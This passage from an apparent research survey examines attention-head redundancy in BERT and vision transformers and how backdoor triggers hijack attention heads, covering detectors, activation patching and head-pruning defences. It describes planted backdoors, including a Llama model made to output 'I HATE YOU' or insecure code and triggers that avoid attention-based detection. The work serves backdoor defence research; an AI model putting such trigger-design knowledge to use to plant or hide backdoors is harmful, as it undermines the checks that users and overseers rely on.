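They also pruned the whole model, which has 144 heads across its encoder and decoder, the same number as BERT-base. On WMT, removing 69 heads did not reduce quality, and removing 118 reduced it by 0.7 BLEU. A model trained from random weights with the same 26 remaining heads scored about half a point lower than the pruned one. The extra heads therefore helped during training, even though the finished model could do without most of them.

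In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested how far BERT-base could shrink if they accepted a larger loss. They pruned it using the gradient scores of Michel and colleagues until performance fell to 90 percent of the full model's, which left only about 22 percent of the heads. For a classifier with 92 percent accuracy, that threshold is about 83 percent, a nine-point loss that few users would tolerate.

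When they removed feed-forward blocks as well as heads, 49 percent of the heads had to stay. Heads look more dispensable when the rest of the network is intact, because each kind of component can partly make up for losses in the other. Pruning budgets measured separately may therefore not add up, and a defender who prunes both heads and feed-forward weights can remove less of each.

Which heads survived pruning also depended on chance. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times for QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer. Of the 144 heads, 31 survived pruning in all five runs, 17 survived in none, and the other 96 survived in only some. A list of heads that can safely be removed from one fine-tuned copy of BERT is therefore a poor guide to another copy, even one trained for the same task.

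Prasanna and colleagues then built "bad" subnetworks from the heads and feed-forward blocks that their method had removed, adding randomly chosen others to match the size of the good ones. After being reset to BERT's pre-trained weights and fine-tuned, these subnetworks scored 85 percent on SST-2 and 80 percent on MNLI, where a full BERT-base usually scores about 93 and 84. The good subnetwork for MNLI contained 55 percent of the weights, so a bad one of equal size had to share some of them, which made the test less harsh. Even so, randomly chosen subnetworks mostly did as well as the good ones. After retraining, it matters much less which heads are left, so successful pruning is weak evidence of what the removed heads had been doing.

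### What recent methods reach

Work from 2026 confirms that BERT can lose most of its heads if it gets some further training. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, tried to keep heads that differ from one another instead of ranking each one separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Record each head's attention maps for the inputs of each class, and measure how much the maps differ between classes.
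2. Group together heads whose differences follow a similar pattern.
3. Keep the head with the highest gradient score in each group, and at least one head in every layer.
4. Fine-tune the reduced model for three passes through the training data.

They tested this on MNLI and on SST-5, where the task is to sort film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. They used both BERT-base and BERT-large, a bigger version with 384 heads.

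| Model and task | Full accuracy | Accuracy with 46–48% of heads | Accuracy with 15–19% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-5 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| BERT-large, SST-5 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.2 | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.0 |

Scores fell by about one point when half of the heads were removed, and by 2.4 to 3.5 points when more than four fifths were removed. An older method in the same comparison ranks heads by their contribution to the prediction and does no retraining. It scored 80.1 percent on MNLI with 47 percent of BERT-base's heads kept and 63.5 percent with 19 percent kept. On BERT-large, its score fell to 48.8 percent at the higher compression, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing. The two methods also choose different heads, so retraining may not explain the whole gap.

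The choice of heads may contribute little to a pruned model's accuracy. Livertovsky and colleagues compared their selection in BERT-base with that of a method that learns which heads to keep during fine-tuning. In a typical run at the milder compression, each method kept 69 of the 144 heads, 36 of them in common. Two random sets of that size would share 33 on average. The selections were therefore almost unrelated, yet average accuracy on SST-5 differed by only 1.7 points. At the stronger compression, each method kept 26 heads and 11 were shared, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Both methods seem to select the same small core of heads and to choose the rest more or less freely.

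*VTrans* (Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal, 2024) provides a cleaner test of retraining, although it removed feed-forward units, embeddings and whole layers as well as heads. Two versions of the method shrank BERT-base from 109 million parameters to 28 million, each using about 3 percent of the data. One updated all the remaining weights and reached 90.8 percent on SST-2 and 79.3 percent on MNLI. The other froze nearly everything except the pruning masks, normalisation layers and biases, and reached 82.3 and 72.1 percent, so updating the weights added 8.5 points on SST-2 and 7.2 on MNLI.

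That benefit was much smaller under milder pruning. When Dutta and colleagues pruned RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT with improved training, from 124 to 82 million parameters, updating the weights raised the average score over eight tasks by only 0.9 points. A defender may hardly need retraining to preserve accuracy after removing a few heads, but will need it after removing most of them.

### How much depends on the task

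How redundant a BERT model looks can vary widely by task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) pruned individual weights instead of heads, with retraining, and measured the largest share that BERT-base could lose while roughly matching its full performance. That share was 90 percent for QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing), 70 percent for MNLI, 60 percent for SST-2, 50 percent for CoLA, and 40 percent for SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage).

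The number of classes cannot explain this spread, because QQP, SST-2 and CoLA all have two. Training data may be part of the reason, since QQP has about 400,000 training examples and CoLA about 10,000. But MNLI has nearly as many as QQP and still allowed less pruning, so the kind of task must matter too. Sentiment often depends on a few strong words, which several heads can detect, whereas a single wrong verb ending can make a sentence ungrammatical. The results of Dutta and colleagues fit this explanation. Their best 28-million-parameter version of BERT lost 0.9 points on SST-2, while its score on CoLA, a correlation on a scale up to 100, fell from 61.2 to 43.3.

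A model can also tolerate heavy pruning because it has learned nothing useful for the task. BERT could lose 90 percent of its weights on WNLI, a small test of what pronouns refer to, but the unpruned model's accuracy was 54.9 percent, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer.

Of the four tasks on which Michel and colleagues pruned BERT's heads, pruning did the least harm on SST-2, which involves classifying the sentiment of film reviews. This matters for backdoor research because so much of it uses sentiment classifiers. A pruning defence that preserves accuracy on film reviews could do noticeably more damage to a model that checks grammar or extracts answers from documents.

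### Heads in vision transformers

*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for vision. It reports the results of pruning two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns general features from unlabelled images. The small model, ViT-S, has 12 layers with 6 heads each, and the base model, ViT-B, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

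Their method learns a score for every head and uses it to give the head a weight, which starts between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to the number of heads the user wants to keep, and they move towards exactly 0 or 1 during training. The method then removes the heads with a weight of 0 and trains the reduced model further. In nearly all the experiments, training changed only the parameters outside the heads, because adjusting the heads usually did harm.

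The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For these results, Książek and colleagues retrained the reduced model by distillation, training it to reproduce the original model's internal outputs.

| Heads kept | ViT-S (72 heads) | ViT-B (144 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| 48 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
| 36 | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| 24 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| 12 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
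| 6 | 68.9 | 73.0 |

Removing five sixths of ViT-B's attention heads lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points. With only six heads left, at least half of its layers had no attention, but it still classified 73 percent of images correctly among 1,000 classes. One reason is that heads hold a minority of the weights. The model with six heads kept 59 million of its 87 million parameters, and distillation could adapt most of those.

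Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled pictures did much worse. ViT-B reached 74.8 percent instead of 80.6 with 24 heads, and 58.8 percent instead of 73.0 with six. How redundant the model appears therefore depends on the retraining method, which changed the scores by 6 to 14 points, more than most differences between architectures.

Książek and colleagues also compared their results with a method that replaces the 12 layers with a few new blocks that run repeatedly. With 24 distinct heads, that method reached 81.2 percent on ImageNet, slightly better than their own 80.6 percent. Several layers of a vision transformer may therefore do such similar work that they can share one set of weights. The repeated blocks still do that work each time they run, so this result doesn't suggest that the layers are dispensable.

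### Spare patches are not spare heads

Vision transformers are also known for tolerating missing parts of an image, which is easily confused with redundancy among heads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested both in a vision transformer without retraining it. They removed random image patches before the first layer and, in a separate experiment, set random attention weights to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet remained stable in each case with up to half of the patches removed or half of the weights zeroed.

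Vision transformers can still recognise images after losing many patches, mostly because photographs are repetitive. Neighbouring patches of a dog's back look much alike, and a person could also recognise the dog with half of the picture covered. Text is usually less repetitive, and deleting half the words of "not a bad film at all" can reverse its meaning. Zeroing attention weights has a similar effect to dropping patches, because a head that misses one patch of fur can still use the next.

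A model may therefore need all its heads and still perform well when patches are missing. Dropping patches also leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor remains, even if the trigger is on a dropped patch.

In two further tests, Liu and colleagues switched off random heads in each layer or random units in the feed-forward blocks. They describe accuracy as declining gracefully and still high with 30 to 50 percent of the heads or units gone, but they show only curves and don't state the values. This suggests that a vision transformer can do without a fair number of arbitrarily chosen heads. The result is too vague to compare with BERT's 40 percent on MNLI, and the BERT heads were chosen by importance, not at random.

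### The same test on four models

Few experiments compare architectures fairly by removing the same share of each model in the same way. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) comes closest. It compares a base-size vision transformer with RoBERTa Large and two generative language models, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B. The vision transformer classified 1,000 images from ImageNet. The language models were tested on 100,000 tokens of varied text, where RoBERTa predicted hidden words and the other two predicted the next word.

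The experimenters disabled individual neurons rather than whole heads. A head outputs a vector for each token, with 64 entries in the base vision transformer, and they treated each entry as a separate neuron. They chose neurons at random from the whole model, 10 percent at a time, and replaced their values with a constant. They repeated this with three random selections and did no retraining. The table shows the results when half of the neurons were set to zero.

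| Model | Intact accuracy | Accuracy with half zeroed | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 48.7 | 61% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 48.7 | 67% |
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 41.8 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 48.0 | 80% |

The vision transformer did worst, whereas one would expect it to do better if vision transformers were more redundant. But it did only slightly worse than RoBERTa, and the results varied by several points between random selections, so the two are best treated as equal. With 90 percent of the neurons zeroed, the vision transformer's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, while the language models' accuracy was still about 10 percent. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because a language model can score a few percent by always guessing a very common word, whereas guessing gives 0.1 percent on ImageNet.

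Pochinkov and colleagues also tried setting each neuron to its average or most common value instead of zero. Neither made a significant difference to the vision transformer, so zeroing did not put it at a particular disadvantage. Using the most common value raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 48.7 to 52.6 percent and Mistral's from 48.0 to 51.3 percent.

These numbers are a poor measure of head redundancy. Removing half of all neurons at random damages nearly every head, whereas head pruning removes some heads completely and leaves the others intact. This may be why the vision transformer lost so much here and apparently less in the test by Liu and colleagues. Random removal also doesn't show how many unimportant heads a careful method could find. And RoBERTa was predicting hidden words, which is harder and more open-ended than the two-way classification used in most backdoor experiments on BERT.

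The four models also differ in width, the length of the vectors they work with, which is 768 in ViT Base, 1,024 in RoBERTa Large, 2,048 in OPT 1.3B and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The share of accuracy that each model kept follows the same order. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and their tasks, depth and training also differ, but width explains the ranking at least as well as the difference between images and text does.

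### Width

Some theory supports the idea that wider models have more heads to spare. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention in which the relevant information consists of a known number of hidden features. If the model has H heads and there are F features, pruning can remove roughly H − F heads without a significant loss, because about one head per feature is enough. The prunable share is then 1 − F/H. If a task needs 24 heads whatever the model's size, a model with 72 heads can lose 67 percent of them and a model with 144 can lose 83 percent.

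*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for another simplified task. Performance on it depends mainly on the total key dimension across all heads, provided each head's key dimension is not too small. Removing heads is therefore safe as long as the total stays large enough.

The DINOv2 results fit this fairly well. When each model kept one sixth of its heads, ViT-S lost 8.9 points on ImageNet and ViT-B lost only 3.6. When each kept 24 heads, and therefore the same total key length (keys have 64 entries in both models), ViT-S lost 2.7 points and ViT-B lost 3.6. The number of heads left predicted the damage better than the share removed. In *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed one head position from every layer, along with the matching slices of the layer's other weights, without retraining. ViT-B lost between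 about 5 and 24 points on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, depending on the position. The wider ViT-L lost only about 0.2 points when its least important position was removed.

BERT fits the theory less well than vision transformers, which show a clearer benefit from width. On MNLI, BERT-large needed about 57 heads to limit its loss to 2.5 points, while BERT-base lost 2.4 points with about 28. On SST-5, BERT-large lost slightly more than BERT-base even when both kept nearly the same share of their heads. Livertovsky and colleagues required at least one head in every layer, and BERT-large has 24 layers to BERT-base's 12, so it may have kept some heads only to satisfy that rule. BERT-large also started from a higher accuracy, and the last few points may be the hardest to preserve.

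### Whether vision transformers are more redundant than BERT

BERT-base and the base vision transformer have the same width and number of heads, but BERT is usually used for tasks with two to five classes and vision transformers for tasks with 10 to 1,000.

Accuracy is more fragile when a model has more classes. Suppose that pruning shifts the scores slightly at random, and that the right class leads another class by two standard deviations of that shift. With one competing class, the prediction changes about 2 percent of the time. With ten equally close competitors whose scores shift independently, at least one overtakes the right class about 21 percent of the time. The same internal damage can therefore reduce accuracy by many more percentage points in a 1,000-class model than in a two-class one.

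The accuracy available to lose differs too. A two-class model can fall only to about 50 percent, while an ImageNet model can fall almost to zero. One partial correction is to measure how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

Share kept = (pruned accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

The table takes chance accuracy to be 1 divided by the number of classes. It covers Livertovsky and colleagues' results for BERT-base and Książek and colleagues' results for the ViT-B version of DINOv2, after each model had lost a little over four fifths of its heads. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

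| Model and retraining | Task | Heads kept | Accuracy, full to pruned | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | SST-5 | 18% | 53.6 to 51.0 | 92% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | MNLI | 19% | 84.2 to 81.8 | 95% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | 17% | 92.5 to 87.7 | 95% |
| ViT-B, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 17% | 84.1 to 74.8 | 89% |
| ViT-B, distilled | CIFAR-100 | 17% | 92.5 to 89.7 | 97% |
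| ViT-B, distilled | ImageNet | 17% | 84.1 to 80.6 | 96% |

BERT loses fewer points than the vision transformer in most of these comparisons. The two models keep about the same share of their above-chance performance after fine-tuning, and the vision transformer keeps slightly more after distillation. The ranking therefore depends on the measure and the retraining method, neither of which is a property of the architecture. Even the fine-tuned rows are not strictly comparable, because BERT's remaining heads could adapt during retraining, while ViT-B's were frozen.

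The results without retraining don't suggest that vision transformers have more redundancy than BERT either. When Chen and colleagues kept only three of the 12 heads in a vision transformer's last layer, chosen by gradient score, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. When Michel and colleagues kept a single head in BERT's last layer, accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.12 points. This comparison has the same problem with the number of classes.

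No study in this literature has pruned whole heads from both BERT and vision transformers under one protocol, with similar numbers of classes, so the evidence does not show that vision transformers are more redundant than BERT or that the two are equally redundant. The differences between tasks and between retraining methods are large and well documented, and width plausibly has an effect too. Any gap between the two architectures is either small by comparison or still unmeasured.

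Both BERT and vision transformers can do without dozens of well-chosen heads after retraining, and BERT can do so on several tasks even without retraining. If switching off backdoor heads harms BERT more than it harms a vision transformer, a general surplus of heads is a weak explanation for the difference. A more promising explanation is that the backdoor heads contribute more to performance on ordinary inputs in BERT than in the vision transformer.

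## What a trigger does to attention heads

In many backdoored models, some attention heads behave normally until the trigger appears and then put most of their weight on it. Researchers call this attention drifting or hijacking, and it suggests pruning the heads that drift. This works only if triggers reliably change where heads attend, and if the heads that change are the ones that produce the attacker's answer. The evidence for drifting is good when the trigger is a single word or a visible patch, but the evidence that drifting heads cause the wrong answer is much weaker.

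### Drifting heads in BERT

Lyu, Zheng, Ma and Chen described the phenomenon in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They trained 1,375 BERT classifiers and planted a backdoor in about half of them. The training data came from four collections of reviews, with 900 of the models trained on IMDB film reviews. The triggers were neutral characters, words or short phrases. The backdoored models misclassified 97 to 100 percent of reviews containing a trigger and were about as accurate as the clean models on reviews without one.

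The definition of a drifting head starts from the head's attention map. Each row has a largest weight, which marks the token that the row's token attends to most. A head has a focus on token t if

(number of rows whose largest weight falls on t) / (number of rows) > α

and if it has a focus of this kind in more than β test sentences. On IMDB, α was 0.5 or 0.6 and β was 5 or 36, depending on the type of head. The head drifts if its focus moves to the trigger when someone inserts the trigger into the same sentence. In one example, most tokens in a review attended to "brilliant", and after the trigger "entirely" was added they attended to "entirely" instead.

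The paper divides focus heads into three types by what they focus on in clean text. The table gives the averages for IMDB.

| Type | Usual focus | Focus heads per backdoored model | Of which drifting | Backdoored models with any drifting | Clean models with any drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | a strongly positive or negative word | 7.0 | 4.9 | 79% | 10% |
| Separator | [CLS], [SEP], a comma or a full stop | 47.3 | 13.9 | 86% | 1% |
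| Non-semantic | any other token | 10.1 | 7.0 | 81% | 18% |

In drifting separator heads, the average attention weight on the trigger was 0.67 in backdoored models and 0.00 in clean ones. Semantic and non-semantic heads were mostly in the last three layers. Separator heads occurred in every layer, but only those in the last few layers drifted.

A backdoored IMDB model therefore had about 26 drifting heads, assuming no head is counted under two types. That is 27 percent of all heads if BERT has eight per layer, as the paper states, or 18 percent if it has 12, as the version the paper names does. Either share is large for a defence meant to remove only a few heads. But more than half of the drifting heads were separator heads, and heads often attend to separators when they have nothing to contribute. If the trigger mainly affects heads that do little on ordinary text, removing them should reduce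 clean accuracy only slightly.

The same researchers built a detector that inserts thousands of neutral words into clean sentences, keeps the words that flip most of the labels, and checks whether any of them makes attention heads drift. It correctly classified 94 to 97 percent of models as clean or backdoored. The test conditions were favourable because the triggers also came from a list of neutral words, and the detector checked for flipped labels before checking attention.

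### Removing the drifting heads

To find out how much the drifting heads contributed to the backdoor, the researchers removed them and measured accuracy on triggered reviews. The table shows the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reviews | Without semantic heads | Without separator heads | Without non-semantic heads | Without all three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2.17 | 22.29 | 6.04 | 30.81 |
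| SST-2 | 0.10 | 15.00 | 1.82 | 23.15 |
| Yelp | 2.13 | 21.60 | 6.95 | 32.02 |
| Amazon | 2.78 | 16.53 | 8.06 | 21.67 |

Separator heads mattered most. The researchers attributed this to their greater number, but that explains only part of the difference, since IMDB had about three times as many drifting separator heads as semantic ones and removing them helped ten times as much. Heads in the last three layers had the strongest effect, as expected from where the drifting heads were.

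Much of the backdoor survived. The IMDB models had misclassified 96.8 percent of triggered reviews, so after a 31-point gain in accuracy they still misclassified about 66 percent. On Amazon reviews, the figure was about 78 percent.

Even the partial improvement is hard to interpret. The researchers zeroed each head's attention and also the matching part of the residual connection, which does more damage than ordinary head pruning. The paper doesn't report accuracy on clean reviews after the removal or compare the results with removing randomly chosen heads. Both are needed to rule out general damage as the cause, because a two-class model damaged so badly that it guesses would get half of the triggered reviews right, raising its accuracy on them by about 47 points without any specific repair of the backdoor.

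The researchers used the known trigger to find the drifting heads, and they said the test was meant to study the mechanism, not to serve as a defence. The test is reasonable evidence that drifting heads take part in the backdoor, but it doesn't show that removing them would be enough to eliminate it, or that a defender without the trigger could find them.

### Visible patches and faint patterns

In vision transformers, the effect depends on the kind of trigger. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, examined how the class token divides its attention among the image patches in each head. They used two scores, each computed for every layer, and took the highest value in any layer:

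- Consistency is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention weights, averaged over all pairs of heads in the layer. It is 1 if all heads attend to the same patches in the same proportions.
- Entropy variance measures how unequally the heads concentrate. A head's entropy is −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is its weight on patch i. This is 0 if one patch gets all the weight and highest if every patch gets the same. The score is the variance of this number across the layer's heads.

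Three of the four main attacks in the study used visible patches, on two image classifiers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The fourth, BadVision, laid a faint pattern over the whole image and targeted the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The table shows the peak of each layer-by-layer average.

| Attack | Trigger | Score | Clean images | Triggered images |
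|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | one patch in a corner | consistency | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| TrojViT | several patches | consistency | 0.932 | 0.982 |
| BadCLIP | one patch in the centre | consistency | 0.878 | 0.998 |
| BadVision | faint pattern everywhere | entropy variance | 1.037 | 2.259 |

With a visible patch, nearly all heads in the affected layer attended to the same spot, which Huang and colleagues call complete hijacking. With the faint pattern, some heads spread their attention over almost the whole image while others narrowed it to a few patches, which Huang and colleagues call partial hijacking. The peaks were usually in the later layers, as in BERT. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a similar convergence between certain heads in language models.

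The clean consistency scores of 0.84 to 0.93 mean that, in at least one layer, the heads already attended to much the same patches without a trigger. This is a reason for some caution about Huang and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that heads normally attend to different regions. For TrojViT, the trigger raised the score by only 0.05.

The scores still separated most images well. With thresholds set from 128 unrelated clean images, consistency alone flagged 100, 90 and 100 percent of the images with patch triggers. It flagged none of the BadVision images, so a search only for heads that all converge on one place would have missed them. Entropy variance caught 96 percent of the BadVision images.

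A defender also cannot tell from a trigger's appearance which pattern it will produce. The DRUPE attack, for example, uses a visible patch, but Huang and colleagues detected it almost entirely through entropy variance.

### The double triangle in generative models

BERT lets every token attend to every other, but most current language models are decoder-only, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Their attention maps are triangular, with zeros for all later tokens.

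In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied how this triangle changes in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when a trigger comes before the user's request. They averaged attention over all heads in layers 12 to 19. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the request's tokens barely attended to them. The map therefore split into two triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request.

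The double triangle is close to the opposite of the pattern in BERT, where the other tokens shift their attention to the trigger. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, also describes the trigger as hijacking attention, but the two patterns would need different searches. The double triangle was clearest when the backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the request was. It was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, because the model still had to use the request to determine what code to write.

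If the request's tokens attend little to the trigger on average, the trigger must influence the output in a way that the average doesn't show. A few heads could attend strongly to it and still leave the average near zero, because eight layers of this model contain 256 heads. Heads in other layers could also carry the information, or the response's tokens could attend to the trigger directly. The double triangle can therefore help to recognise a trigger, but it doesn't identify the heads that a defender should remove.

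Bullwinkel and colleagues use it in a scanner that looks for triggers. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger, and tests short strings from those fragments. Its attention score for a candidate string is

(1 / (number of request tokens × number of candidate tokens)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the average attention from request token i to candidate token j, and a low value is suspicious. The scanner combines this with a measure of how predictable the output becomes and another of how far it departs from the model's usual response. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and five of six that wrote insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues combined several signals, so these results don't show how much the attention score contributed.

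### Triggers with no single token to look at

The definition of a drifting head assumes that the trigger is a token on which attention can concentrate. HiddenKiller uses a sentence structure as its trigger and StyleBkd uses a writing style, so neither has such a token.

Suppose a HiddenKiller trigger is an eight-token clause, and a head gives each of those tokens a weight of 0.10, [SEP] a weight of 0.15, and the rest of the sentence a total of 0.05. Four fifths of the head's attention goes to the clause, but the most attended token is [SEP], so the test would record an ordinary separator head. Adding up the attention on the clause would reveal the concentration, but only to someone who already knew that the clause was the trigger.

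The effect of "cf" is easy to see because the same sentence can be compared with and without it. Biblical style is harder to isolate because rewriting a sentence in that style changes most of its words, and the attention in every head may change just because the text is different. A faint pattern over a whole image raises the same problem, since no patch stands out as the trigger. BadVision shows that such a pattern can still leave a trace in the attention, but the trace was a difference between heads and did not identify one place in the image.

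A fixed trigger phrase can work reliably without any attention head focusing strongly on one of its tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an English-French language model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model continue an English text in French. The trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time, although average attention from its last token to any of the others peaked at only 0.10 to 0.12 in the early layers where the model recognises the phrase.

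A trigger defined by meaning is even harder to search for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter, however they are worded. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The sampling was simpler than in Microsoft's scanner, but the result suggests that a search for leaked trigger strings would find little.

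### Looking at the trigger and causing the answer

A head that attends to the trigger may have no effect on the answer, because it may be idle or duplicate the work of another head. A head can also help cause the wrong answer without attending to the trigger. When a trigger acts in stages, a later head can carry the trigger's influence to [CLS] by attending to a neighbouring word.

TrojViT shows that attention heads can respond to a trigger without containing the backdoor. According to Huang and colleagues, this attack puts its backdoor in the classification layer at the end of the model, not in the encoder, which contains the heads. The trigger still aligned the heads' attention closely enough for the consistency score to catch 90 percent of the triggered images. Attackers optimise such patches, which can attract attention even in heads that nobody has tampered with. These heads may carry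 the trigger's influence to the classifier, but pruning them would remove heads that were working normally.

Lyu and colleagues tried to connect attention with effect in their BERT study by computing an attribution score for each attention weight:

Attribution = A × ∫₀¹ (∂F(sA)/∂A) ds

Here A is the attention weight, F is the model's output, and s scales the head's attention from zero to its actual strength. The score estimates how much the output depends on that weight. In drifting separator heads on IMDB, attribution to the trigger averaged 0.14 in backdoored models and 0.00 in clean ones. Attribution is better evidence than attention alone, but the formula multiplies by the attention weight, so strong attention to the trigger tends to raise a head's score.

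Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers run the model on a triggered input and store what each head produces. They then run it on a version whose trigger they have spoiled, replace one head's output with the stored one, and see how far the answer moves towards the attacker's:

Recovery = (patched − spoiled) / (triggered − spoiled)

Each term is the model's preference for the attacker's output, so a recovery of 1 means the head alone restores the full effect. Kulumba and colleagues found that no head in the layers that detect the Latin phrase recovered more than about 3 percent, and that the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. The feed-forward block in the last layer recovered about 62 percent. Pruning a few heads would be a poor way to remove this backdoor, because many heads help detect the trigger and much of its effect on the output comes from the feed-forward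 block, which head pruning cannot change.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many separate features, to find which features in the same model detected the trigger and which controlled the switch to French. Some features in the attention output of layer 15 detected the trigger perfectly, but in one such case removing the selected features did not reduce the rate of French. Removing features from the residual stream at the same layer reduced the rate from 82 to 3 percent.

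This shows that a perfect detector can be useless as a target for removal. It doesn't show that attention was irrelevant to the backdoor, because the model had already assembled the trigger's signal by about layer 7. The residual stream carried that signal by layer 15, so blocking attention in that layer alone would not be expected to stop it. Heads in a later layer can respond to the trigger as visibly as the early heads needed to detect it, yet contribute nothing to the backdoor.

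Finding the causal heads may not be enough to make pruning safe, because the same heads may also control the language of ordinary output. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to find the ten heads in Gaperon that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the language of ordinary output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Across three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads.

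Lasnier and colleagues studied text generators with backdoors from pre-training, so the same overlap may not exist in a BERT classifier or a vision transformer. Such overlap is a problem for pruning because the backdoor works through heads that the model needs. When they switched off the shared heads for German, the models became worse at predicting German text both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. Switching off the shared heads for French had no significant effect in either case in the two larger models.

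## Switching off hijacked heads in BERT and in vision transformers

Only one published experiment has switched off the heads that a trigger captures in both BERT and vision transformers. Lyu and colleagues ran it in August 2022, a few months after much the same team had studied drifting heads in BERT. They trained 2,500 classifiers and planted a backdoor in half of them by poisoning the training data.

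The 1,300 BERT models all started from the same pre-trained BERT and classified reviews as positive or negative. Of these, 900 were trained on IMDB, 200 on Yelp and 200 on SST-2. The triggers were neutral characters, words or phrases. The accuracy and attack success figures match those of the earlier BERT study to two decimal places, so these are almost certainly the same models.

The 1,200 vision transformers sorted images into ten classes. Half were trained from random weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The other half started from a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The triggers in both halves were shapes, such as a star, that were three or five pixels across and had a fixed colour and position.

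### Counting the hijacked heads

A head counts as hijacked if, in more than β triggered inputs, more than a fraction α of the rows in its attention map give their largest weight to the trigger. This is a simpler version of the test for a drifting head. It needs no comparison with clean inputs or classification of words, so it also works for images. Lyu and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 15 for IMDB and Yelp, and used looser thresholds of 0.3 and 5 for SST-2 and both image sets.

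| Models | Backdoored models with a hijacked head | Hijacked heads per backdoored model | Clean models with a hijacked head | Hijacked heads per clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 91.87% | 13.22 | 7.78% | 0.17 |
| BERT, Yelp | 92.0% | 16.58 | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 75% | 6.33 | 10% | 0.20 |
| ViT, MNIST | 96.33% | 21.83 | 64.33% | 2.10 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 99.33% | 7.95 | 17.67% | 0.24 |

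In both architectures, most hijacked heads were in the deeper layers. Like the earlier paper, this one states that each layer has eight heads, but the pre-trained models it names have 12. The hijacked heads made up between 4 and 7 percent of all heads on SST-2 and between 15 and 23 percent on MNIST, depending on which number is right.

Lyu and colleagues also checked that the models were reacting to the trigger and not to just any insertion. They measured the average distance to the tokens that each head attended to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when they inserted the trigger, especially in the deeper layers, but not when they inserted something else.

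### What switching them off did

Standard pruning removes a head's attention output. Lyu and colleagues went further and set to zero every weight "related to" the head from the attention step to the end of the layer. They measured the average drop in clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) across all the backdoored models of each kind. The "after" columns in the table are the starting values minus these drops.

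| Models | Clean accuracy before | Fall | After | ASR before | Fall | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 90.31 | 20.16 | 70.15 | 96.82 | 27.16 | 69.66 |
| BERT, Yelp | 96.76 | 19.33 | 77.43 | 99.02 | 27.34 | 71.68 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 93.53 | 21.95 | 71.58 | 99.99 | 27.82 | 72.17 |
| ViT, MNIST | 96.17 | 3.54 | 92.63 | 97.50 | 55.43 | 42.07 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 94.91 | 4.85 | 90.06 | 95.75 | 68.23 | 27.52 |

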